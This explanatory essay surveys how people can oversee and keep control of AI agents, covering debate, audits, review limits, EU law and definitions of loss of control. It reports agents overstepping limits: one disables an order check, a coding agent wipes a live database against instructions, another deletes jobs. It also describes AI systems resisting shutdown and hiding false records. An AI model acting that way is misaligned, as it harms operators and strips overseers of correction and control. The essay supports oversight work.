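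In the 2018 theory, the honest debater may need an impossible amount of computation. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount, even if its opponent can use vastly more. The judge needs only a small, fixed number of human judgements, however long the task is. This result assumes that the debaters can write the task as a precise sequence of steps, some of which may be questions to a person.

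### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

Suppose two systems debate whether a number with thousands of digits is prime. The first argues that it is, dividing the possible factors into two ranges and claiming that neither contains one. The second can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can show this without finding any factors. But it has no practical way to find the factors, so it can't tell which range to dispute. If it picks the wrong range in any round, it loses the debate even though the number isn't prime.

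Without intending to mislead, an agent may put forward a research argument with a thousand steps that all look reasonable, while an expert is sure from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong. A debate that requires the expert to name the faulty step would favour the agent.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one side breaks its argument into smaller claims. The challenger estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to name one faulty step. The first side then has to say which estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the answer much.

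Many long arguments don't meet this condition. If a conclusion depends on a thousand independent steps, lowering the chance that each step is right from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that they are all right from 100% to about 37%. Separate lines of evidence for the conclusion can make an argument more stable, but not every problem has them.

### Checking a proof by reading a few places

The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), a 1992 result from computer science, seems to offer a simple way to check records that are too long to read. It shows that a writer can rewrite any formal proof so that a reader can check it by looking at a fixed number of randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. The reader will always accept a correct proof, and will reject any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. After 20 independent checks, the chance of accepting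 a false statement is less than one in a million.

This works because the special form spreads every error across the whole text. For example, a simple code can represent a message of ten zeros and ones by recording, for every possible group of its digits, whether their sum is odd or even. The coded message has 1,024 entries, one for each group, including the empty one. If two messages differ in at least one digit, their coded versions differ in exactly 512 entries, so a random entry has a 50% chance of showing the difference. A full proof system also tests whether the entries are consistent with one another and with the rules of the proof.

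An ordinary log does not spread errors like this. If one of the 412 lines in the retailer's scheduler log is wrong, a reader who checks one line at random has a 1 in 412 chance of picking it. The agent that switched off the duplicate check recorded the change in a single entry, and no other entry had to be different as a result.

In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy described how one reliable personal computer could check many supercomputers running unreliable software. The input and output had to be written in a special code, because the checker would otherwise miss small changes.

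An AI company could in principle use such methods to prove that a particular model produced a particular transcript. That would help an investigator who suspected that someone had changed the transcript or used another model. But the proof would cover only the calculation that produced the agent's words, so it would not show whether 0.62 was a better value than 0.70.

### What people can specify

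All of these methods need a precise description of a correct result. For example, the retailer could write a rule that flags any two identical orders placed within 24 hours. A simple program could apply this rule to every order and reveal the effect of the disabled check, even if nobody read the agent's transcript. The rule would also flag some genuine repeat orders, and it would miss problems that nobody had anticipated.

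Turning an intention into a precise rule is difficult. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. No program can therefore be guaranteed to translate every informal request into the rule its author meant. This result concerns the worst cases, and a mathematician can often settle an ordinary ambiguity by asking the author.

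People can measure the results of some decisions that are hard to explain. The retailer could run the forecast for 900 products with both 0.70 and 0.62 for eight weeks, and compare the predictions with actual sales. If 0.62 did clearly better, the retailer would have a good reason to keep it without knowing why it worked. But the retailer would not know whether 0.62 would still work after a new competitor opened or the retailer changed its prices.

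Research decisions are harder to test this way. When an agent chooses one experiment over another, the company usually sees only the results of the one it chose. A sensible choice may fail by chance, and the benefits of a good one may take years to appear. People may also disagree about what makes a decision wise, for example whether faster progress is worth greater risk.

Debate could help if the two sides could reduce a research decision to small questions that a person can answer reliably. A person might be able to judge whether two experiments measure the same thing, or whether a cost estimate left something out. But a good research decision often depends on weighing many such considerations together, and a person who answers one small question may not know about the others. Software can confirm that an experiment's code calculated an average correctly, but someone who understands the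 research still has to judge whether the experiment was worth running.

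## Rules that keep AI work within human understanding

If people must understand a piece of work to judge it, an organisation can hold the work back until somebody understands it, or have its agents produce less. Both kinds of rule slow the work down, and few organisations have tried them on AI work.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people rather than code. Auditors follow an AI company's work from the inside and choose a contribution. A contribution is a piece of work with one purpose, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained, and may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much of it AI did.

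Auditors can choose contributions at random, or because they are important or show warning signs such as very little human review. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. Like random samples of transcripts, random audits could easily miss a single bad case.

Contributors hear about the audit only after the auditors have studied the work, and the meeting follows soon afterwards to leave little time for cramming. It lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination of a thesis. Contributors may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after approving the work. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone in the group can answer each important question.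 The required depth depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions | A thorough explanation, with reasons |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good general knowledge and proper care |
| Limited | The model's inner workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

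The third tier makes the audit feasible, since nobody can fully explain how modern models work. It also lets a team pass without knowing why its model behaves as it does. The retailer's change from 0.70 to 0.62 would fall under the first tier because it was a design decision. The employee who approved it would probably fail unless a colleague could explain the new value.

After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that someone has filled the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release work, and the company has to undo affected releases. A gap in a less important area leads to a conditional pass with a deadline. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

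Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. A large AI company could easily spare that time. The estimate excludes the larger burden, which would be the time staff spend studying work they would otherwise have approved and the delays to releases when audits are failed. Auditors in the trial would have no power to stop anything.

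No AI company has yet tried these audits. Nuclear reactor operators and pilots have to pass examinations on the systems they run, but engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than anyone understands AI models. A trial might also be hard to interpret, because auditors who found no gaps in the staff's understanding might have asked the wrong questions.

The most obvious way to cheat is to rehearse, and follow-up questions are the main defence. In one hypothetical case accompanying the proposal, a team describes its system's architecture well but fails on a follow-up question. In another, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands what it left out. A pass therefore shows that the team understood its decision, not that the decision was good. The proposal also forbids managers from punishing individuals for a failed audit. That reduces the temptation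 to cheat, but a team whose release is at stake will still want to prepare. The audit achieves its purpose if the team prepares by studying its agents' work before approving it.

A company with strict audits might fall behind a rival with lax ones or none. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want outside auditors and, eventually, a legal requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to employees' access, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

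### How much understanding is enough

In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (2026), Lin and coauthors argue for a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the cognitive integrity threshold. Below it, people may still go through the steps of oversight, but without real oversight. As Bodkin and colleagues describe the proposal, organisations would regularly test people without AI help and take corrective action if their understanding had fallen too low.

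The threshold is a general principle, but Lin and coauthors do not specify how to apply it at a leading AI company or which work should stop after a failed test. Comprehension audits add independent auditors, grades, appeals and a halt to the affected work.

Neither proposal establishes how much understanding is enough. Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature and, in a trial, would want auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement would show that the auditors apply the same standard, but that standard could be too low. Researchers could test the standard by planting errors in later work. If teams that barely passed missed as many errors as teams that failed, the pass mark would need to rise.

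### Limiting what reaches reviewers

Audits leave the volume of work alone unless a team fails. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes to limit the volume directly in places such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work. If *V* submissions arrive in a given period and each takes *L* hours to review properly, reviewers with *C* hours can examine them all only if:

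*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Naito argues that reviewers keep approving submissions but stop examining them properly when their workload stays above capacity and three conditions hold: people or organisations answer for any errors, review capacity grows slowly, and outsiders can submit more with little effort. The argument applies to fields where errors can do severe harm and no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct.

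Research on patent examiners found that when a promotion reduced the hours they had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Volume can also rise suddenly. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

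If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, hiring reviewers once postpones overload by a fixed time, while slower growth multiplies the time that is left. Naito therefore considers it more important to slow the growth than to add capacity. Whether that is true for a particular team depends on how busy it already is. For a load that grows by 30% a year, the formula gives these times until overload:

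| Load at the start | No change | Twice as many reviewers | Growth cut to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of capacity | 8.8 years | 11.4 years | 16.5 years |
| 50% of capacity | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 80% of capacity | 0.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Slowing the growth in records helps a team more than hiring does when the team has plenty of spare time, but hiring helps more when it has almost none. A team can avoid overload permanently only if that growth stops or its capacity expands just as fast.

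To limit reviewers' workload, Naito's system uses software to count features of each submission, such as pages, claims and references, and compare them with the median for the field. A patent application with twice the median of all three would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The score ignores what submissions say, since judging the content would take up reviewers' time or depend on an AI model that makes mistakes. Reviewers work up to a fixed total, such as 100 hours a week, and the remaining submissions wait.

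Anyone who exceeded the permitted score or number of submissions would need a verified person to spend time on each excess submission, for example by waiting in an office. If the basic wait were two hours, a submission with eight times the permitted score would require a 16-hour wait. A language model could not do this waiting, even though it can write 100,000 applications cheaply. Naito does not recommend this version, which would be especially hard on disabled people and people in remote areas, and uses it only to show that such a rule is possible.

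No institution has tried the full system. In simulations with assumed values, it postponed overload by a median of three years, from year five to year eight. The advantage disappeared in most simulations if people learned to get around the score within about six years. Patent applicants have adapted to simpler rules before. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, they filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

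The retailer could apply a limit much more easily, because it controls how much its agents do. Suppose employees have 20 hours a week to approve changes to forecasts and order checks, and each change takes half an hour to understand. The retailer could allow 40 changes a week and make the rest wait. But if it limited only the number of changes, agents might bundle several into one, much as pull requests in open-source AI projects have grown longer. A limit on total review time would avoid this. Changes that ordinary software can fully check would not need to count towards the limit.

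Tested AI scanners could also reduce *L*, the time each item takes. People would then have to verify the scanner, as Naito objects, but that takes much less time than reading every transcript. The limit would still matter for the decisions the scanner passes on to people.

### Limiting the number of agents

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants governments to outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten, and cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of what larger groups can do.

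Davenport offers no study to support the figure of ten, and the right number surely depends on the work. One employee might easily supervise 50 agents that rename files but struggle with one that redesigns the sales forecast. A company could also evade the limit by replacing a hundred agents with one that works a hundred times as long.

A ban would also rule out some useful work that people can check in other ways. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody has to read all the agents' records to trust the computer-checked proof. But someone does have to examine those records, not just the proof, to settle the dispute over whether the agents benefited from a mathematician's unpublished work.

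A narrower rule could limit how many agents can communicate with one another. Splitting a hundred agents into ten separate groups of ten would cut the possible channels between pairs of agents from 4,950 to 450. This would make it easier to trace how a mistake spread, but employees would still have to check the work of a hundred agents.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation to limit how quickly AI companies use new models in their own research. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen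 the wait.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much such rules would delay the full automation of AI research. The 60–90 day rule would delay it by about two months if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are medians with high uncertainty.

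A 90-day wait would give staff time to test a new model before it produces more research than they can follow. But the company's older models would keep working, and if they already produce records faster than people can read them, the backlog will grow during the wait. The wait also doesn't require anyone to understand the models' work. A company could require a successful comprehension audit before ending it, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that existing proposals to slow AI development do not require evidence of human understanding.

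Regulators would also have to decide what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. If the threshold were too high, a company could make a series of smaller improvements and never have to wait. Lifland's estimates assume that this doesn't happen.

Competition between countries makes any delay controversial. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

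### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already includes duties on records and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
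| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The retailer's forecasting agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked its job applicants would.

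Requiring companies to keep logs makes it possible to investigate an incident, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can understand the logs. A company can meet the requirement with records like the entry about 0.62, which are complete but don't explain the decision. The company may also delete old files and messages that an investigator would need for context, unless another rule protects them.

How a company designs its logs also determines what the logs can later show. ComplexDiscovery illustrates this with an invented essay and a tutor's questions about it. The essay describes a log that records who approved an action but not how long that person looked at it. Such a log could prove that a manager approved the rejection of a job applicant, but not whether the manager spent ten minutes or ten seconds on the case. The tutor rejects the essay's suggestion that companies design logs mainly to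 defend themselves, but accepts that a log reflects design choices.

Six months is also short for a team with a large backlog. If the retailer's staff read the transcripts in order of arrival, they would still be on the second night's runs after six months. If the six-month minimum applied and the retailer kept nothing longer, it would delete almost every transcript unread. Keeping the logs for ten years would help with later investigations, but it wouldn't help the staff read any faster.

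Articles 14 and 26 come closer to requiring understanding. But Article 14 covers what a system's design makes possible, and a system that one trained person could understand in an hour may still produce a thousand decisions a day. Article 26 requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how many decisions each may handle. Article 14 also calls for overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment with pairs of students, training about such errors made no significant difference.

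### Measuring whether oversight is keeping up

A limit on output is useful only if an organisation can tell when it has been reached. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Four could show that the oversight gap is widening:

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys about AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | People adopt more AI recommendations unchanged and review them less | Staff may understate AI's role |
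| How researchers divide their time | Output grows while time spent on review does not | Time spent doesn't measure attention |
| Faults in AI work, by kind of review and time until discovery | More faults despite the same level of review, or later discovery | Some faults remain undiscovered |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | More high-stakes actions need no approval | A list doesn't show how often agents use a permission |

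Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because one alone can mislead. Suppose the retailer finds 40 faults one quarter and 20 the next. Its agents may have improved, or its staff may have checked less. If time spent on review also fell by half, the second explanation becomes more likely. A company can also test its oversight directly by having an AI system attempt sabotage in a controlled experiment and measuring how often its defences detect the attempts.

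These measures cost money and can expose sensitive information. Software that tracks researchers' time raises privacy concerns, and a survey about major decisions could reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect some of the data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

None of the measures has a threshold at which work should stop. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some figures on automation without committing to limits. They also quote an AI researcher who doubted that a precise limit could capture the danger, because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

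Setting a limit on reviewers' workload is easier. Naito suggests comparing workload with error rates and keeping workload below the point where errors start to rise. The retailer could plant known errors among its approvals and vary the number reviewed per hour. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors at 6 approvals an hour, 79% at 12 and 50% at 24, a limit of about 12 would be reasonable. But as with labelling transcripts for a scanner, this method works only for errors that staff understand, so the retailer couldn't use it to set a limit for changes like the one to 0.62.

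## When lost oversight becomes loss of control

A company that has fallen far behind in reviewing its AI agents' work can usually still switch the agents off. It has lost much of its oversight, but few people would say it has lost control. Whether it later loses control depends on how heavily it comes to rely on the agents and on how control is defined, and the leading definitions differ.

### Active and passive loss of control

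The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by experts from many countries, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Because this definition includes oversight, a company that loses some oversight also loses some control. The report uses "loss of control scenario" only for a much worse situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

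Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by making themselves difficult to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, and those decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. People may also stop checking because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. Competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models how an agent and its human overseer could balance safety and autonomy, also includes volume, describing decisions that become "too complex or numerous" to oversee reliably.

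The retailer fits the description of passive loss, since nobody reads most of its 35,000 weekly transcripts and nobody can judge the change from 0.70 to 0.62. But it hasn't yet lost control, because its staff could turn off the agents tonight and place tomorrow's orders by hand. Passive loss and concealment can also occur together, since a false record can be harder to find among millions of genuine ones.

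The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". This suits passive loss better, because people who depend on an AI system may know exactly how to regain control but be unable to bear the consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

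Even so, the 2026 report's section on loss of control covers only the active form. The report mentions the passive form in a footnote and discusses part of the subject in a section on human autonomy. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "passively ceding control" in its definition.

### Severity and persistence

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they can regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that some past incidents could meet this definition. In one, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after users had told it not to change anything. This incident would not meet the 2025 report's definition,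 because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues therefore propose degrees of loss of control. They grade events by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing:

| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
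| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction |

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on an inflation-adjusted US government threshold for national-level events. By this standard, the Hugging Face attack was probably a deviation.

A search of 130 publications found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so even the lowest was far above the limit for a deviation.

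This method is poorly suited to passive loss. The researchers used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't distinguish a brief disaster from a modest harm that nobody can end. Suppose 10,000 companies each lose $20,000 a year through errors by agents they can no longer do without. The total is $200 million a year, so the losses would take seven years to pass the threshold, even though the harm would be persistent from the beginning. The researchers also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain.

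### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers describe losing control without first saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Control in this sense has four requirements, and the retailer could fail any of them:

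| Requirement | How the retailer could fail |
|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | It wants to sell fewer imported goods, but nobody knows which agents' settings to change |
| A working control loop of sensing, deciding and acting | A transcript shows that an agent disabled the duplicate check, but nobody reads it |
| Requisite variety, meaning enough different responses for the situations that arise | Reviewers can only approve or reject, but many faults need a different remedy |
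| Subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal | Agents cut delivery costs in ways that drive customers away |

On this view, control comes in degrees, and someone always has it at some level. The retailer may have lost control of individual forecast settings while still controlling whether its shelves are full. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of AI-generated evidence, which is easy to produce but hard for courts to verify.

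Chin and colleagues' definition helps identify what has failed, because each requirement points to a different repair. But the definition also makes loss of control very common, and they accept that loss of control has existed for a long time. A government or company therefore can no longer tell from the term alone whether it faces an emergency.

### Ashby's law and the reviewer

The requirement about variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. According to his law of requisite variety, published in 1956, a controller needs enough different responses to counteract the different disturbances it faces. In Ashby's simplest case, the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same result. If there are *D* kinds of disturbance and *R* possible responses, then however well the controller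 chooses:

number of different outcomes ≥ *D* / *R*

Suppose a reviewer faces 12 kinds of events and can approve a change, reject it or ask a colleague. These events will lead to at least four different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the reviewer needs 12 responses. Reviewing usually takes fewer responses than this, because rejecting a change can deal equally well with many different faults.

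Having enough responses doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell the events apart. Ashby also showed that the information a regulator receives limits how much it can control. The employee who looks at 0.62 can approve it, reject it or ask for a new forecast, but has no basis for choosing between them. An employee who approves every such change has only one response in practice. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, the responses it could make, from its effective variety, the responses it will actually use.

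Oversight also depends on timing and volume. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who sees a given entrance only once every three minutes, which leaves an intruder about two and a half minutes to get in unseen. They also note that a company able to answer one legal request for information may fail if a thousand arrive together. The retailer's reviewers have both problems because the agents work at night and produce far more transcripts than the reviewers can read.

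An organisation can restore the balance by giving reviewers more responses, such as the authority to undo a change or pause one group of agents. It can also reduce the variety they face. If the retailer's agents can't edit the order checks at all, reviewers don't have to recognise the many ways an agent might disable one. When AI-written papers overwhelmed a large online research archive, the archive stopped considering computer-science surveys and position papers that had not passed peer review. This restored some control without anyone having to read faster, but the archive turned away some good papers.

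### From unread records to lost control

The argument that a loss of oversight can lead to a passive loss of control has five premises:

1. To control AI systems, people need information about what the systems do and what effects they have.
2. Records supply most of that information.
3. If people don't read or understand the records, some errors stay uncorrected.
4. Uncorrected errors build up while people depend more and more on the systems.
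5. Past some point, stopping the systems or reversing their work costs more than people can bear.

If all five hold, people can lose control even though no AI system has resisted them.

The claim that control needs information is mainly theoretical, and Ashby's work supports it. But people may be able to control a result without knowing how it came about. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without detecting whether heat is escaping through a window or a door.

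Whether records supply most of the information depends on the work. Customers complain about wrong deliveries even if no one reads a transcript. Anthropic's staff noticed the deleted computing jobs even without a log of the agent's work. Records matter most when the effects are slow or hard to see, as when a raised spending limit does no harm until another agent uses it months later.

The claim that errors stay uncorrected has the best empirical support, including the experiments with Anthropic's testers and Skitka's students. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. How much this matters depends on the errors, many of which are harmless.

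The number of unnoticed errors may level off over time. Suppose 50 enter the retailer's systems each week, and 2% of the existing ones disappear each week because someone happens to find them or the affected setting falls out of use. The total will level off at 50/0.02, or 2,500. If the agents do twice as much work, it will level off at 5,000. It will grow without limit only if the work keeps growing or nothing removes the errors.

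Serious errors can still last for years. From 2013 to 2019, Dutch authorities used an automated system to flag supposedly high-risk benefit claims, and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The authorities eventually recognised the mistake, but too late for many of those families.

Some evidence shows that people become dependent on AI. Chin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and then unexpectedly had to continue without it. They solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. According to the 2026 report, one clinical study found that doctors' rate of detecting tumours without AI fell by about six percentage points after they had worked with it for several months. Both studies measured individuals over short periods, so they don't show that an organisation would be unable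 to recover.

At least one company did reverse course. In 2024, the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted it had gone too far and began hiring again. Rehiring was probably easier for Klarna than it would be for a company that had lost rare expertise, because many people can do customer service work.

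The premise about unbearable costs has the least evidence. Suppose the retailer's agents cost it €500,000 a year more than they save, or €2.5 million over its five-year planning period. The retailer will go back to manual ordering if doing so would cost €200,000, but it will keep the agents if the employees who knew how to order have left and going back would cost €5 million.

Now suppose undiscovered errors cost another €1 million a year. The true loss over five years is €7.5 million, so going back would be worth €5 million, but the retailer doesn't know that. It keeps the agents partly because it has become dependent on them and partly because nobody has read the records.

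If one retailer becomes trapped, society hasn't lost control, because customers can go to a competitor. Society would lose control only if many organisations became trapped at the same time. This is possible because they use the same few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. A shared fault could affect many organisations at once, but that would not by itself make the damage permanent.

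*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step from a local failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence. Control may still be adequate even if AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, because the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

### How dependence could become permanent

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his account, AI helps people much more with goals they can measure easily, such as fewer reported crimes, than with goals they can't, such as less crime. At first, people correct a measure when they notice that it doesn't match the goal. As AI systems run more of society, people find it harder to understand what is happening, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The other half of the essay describes an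 active loss of control, in which AI systems seek influence.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is a fictional story about losing control of AI systems. The systems run factories, companies and defences that people no longer understand. When something visibly goes wrong, people improve how they train the systems, and most of these fixes work. But people can judge the systems only by whether the results look good, and anyone who stops using them falls behind competitors.

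Christiano's stories help explain why people might rely more on AI even though errors remain. Suppose a system makes 100 kinds of error, people can notice 60, and engineers fix all of those. The system has improved, but people can't notice any of the 40 kinds that remain. It appears perfect, so people may trust it more than the improvement justifies. The stories are arguments in narrative form, and they don't establish what share of errors people would miss.

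Such a failure can happen without any component breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures to keep a whole system within safe limits. An AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The retailer's forecast changed this way, because three agents made separate decisions that were each reasonable.

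Jan Kulveit and coauthors extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. If AI does more of the work, people may lose some of the influence this gives them, and companies and governments may have less reason to respond to them. In Chin and colleagues' summary, people would be unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

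This could explain why a loss of control would spread and last, but unread records are only a small part of it. People could understand every transcript and still lose bargaining power because nobody needed their labour. Better oversight would help them see what was happening but might not give them the means to stop it.

Speed is central to *Control Inversion* (2025) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He compares people overseeing very capable AI to a chief executive who lives much more slowly than the company's staff. If the staff work 50 times as fast, they complete 50 days of work during one of the executive's eight-hour days. When the executive takes an hour to answer a question, the staff wait for more than six of their working days.

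Even loyal employees would have good reason to make most decisions themselves. They would also write the summaries that the executive reads, and so influence the few decisions the executive still made. Barrett and colleagues describe Aguirre's idea as an inversion in which AI comes to control its human controllers.

The analogy probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary businesses. An executive can set spending limits in advance, and lorries still take a day to deliver goods however fast the agents order them. The analogy fits better where nearly all the work happens inside computers, as in much of AI research.

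### Delegating without losing control

People often delegate without losing control. Chin and colleagues give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog's help but doesn't direct each sheep. Similarly, a delivery company doesn't tell its drivers when to brake. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people sometimes have to give up control of details to achieve a larger goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a society that delegates isn't permanently disempowered if people can still make the important decisions, replace the systems and change the arrangements.

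This is a strong reply to the claim that every unread transcript is a loss of control, but delegation is safest when people can observe the result they care about while they still have time to change it. A shepherd can see where the flock is, and the retailer can count its stock. But the retailer may not see that its forecasts now depend on a single year of sales until an unusual year comes along.

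A person can also stop something without understanding it, because that one response works against many kinds of trouble. Ashby's simplest case therefore doesn't apply. If the retailer's agents are placing absurd orders, an employee can switch them off first and find the cause later.

The power to stop an AI system is useful only if someone notices a reason to use it and the organisation can manage without the system. The retailer could test whether it can manage by switching off its agents for one day every few months, as hospitals test their backup generators. If a day without agents cost €10,000 in January and €80,000 in December, the retailer would know that it was becoming dependent while it could still retrain its staff. It could also use the tests to estimate directly what going back would cost, instead of relying on a general assumption about dependence.

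### Governing what nobody fully understands

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for relying on ordinary institutions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should continue to control. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that people can stay in control without understanding every decision by using audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system may do.

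People often influence or rely on things they don't fully understand. No one fully understands a national economy, but central banks can influence inflation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it worked, and programmers rely on compilers without reading the machine code. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more human jobs to consist of controlling AI, which would add to oversight capacity as the work grows.

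They later clarified that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025, they published a statement of shared views with forecasters who expect much faster change, including Eli Lifland. Both sides agreed that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems, and that AI would no longer be a normal technology if it could do nearly everything people can do. Their reply therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes and how quickly organisations adopt it.

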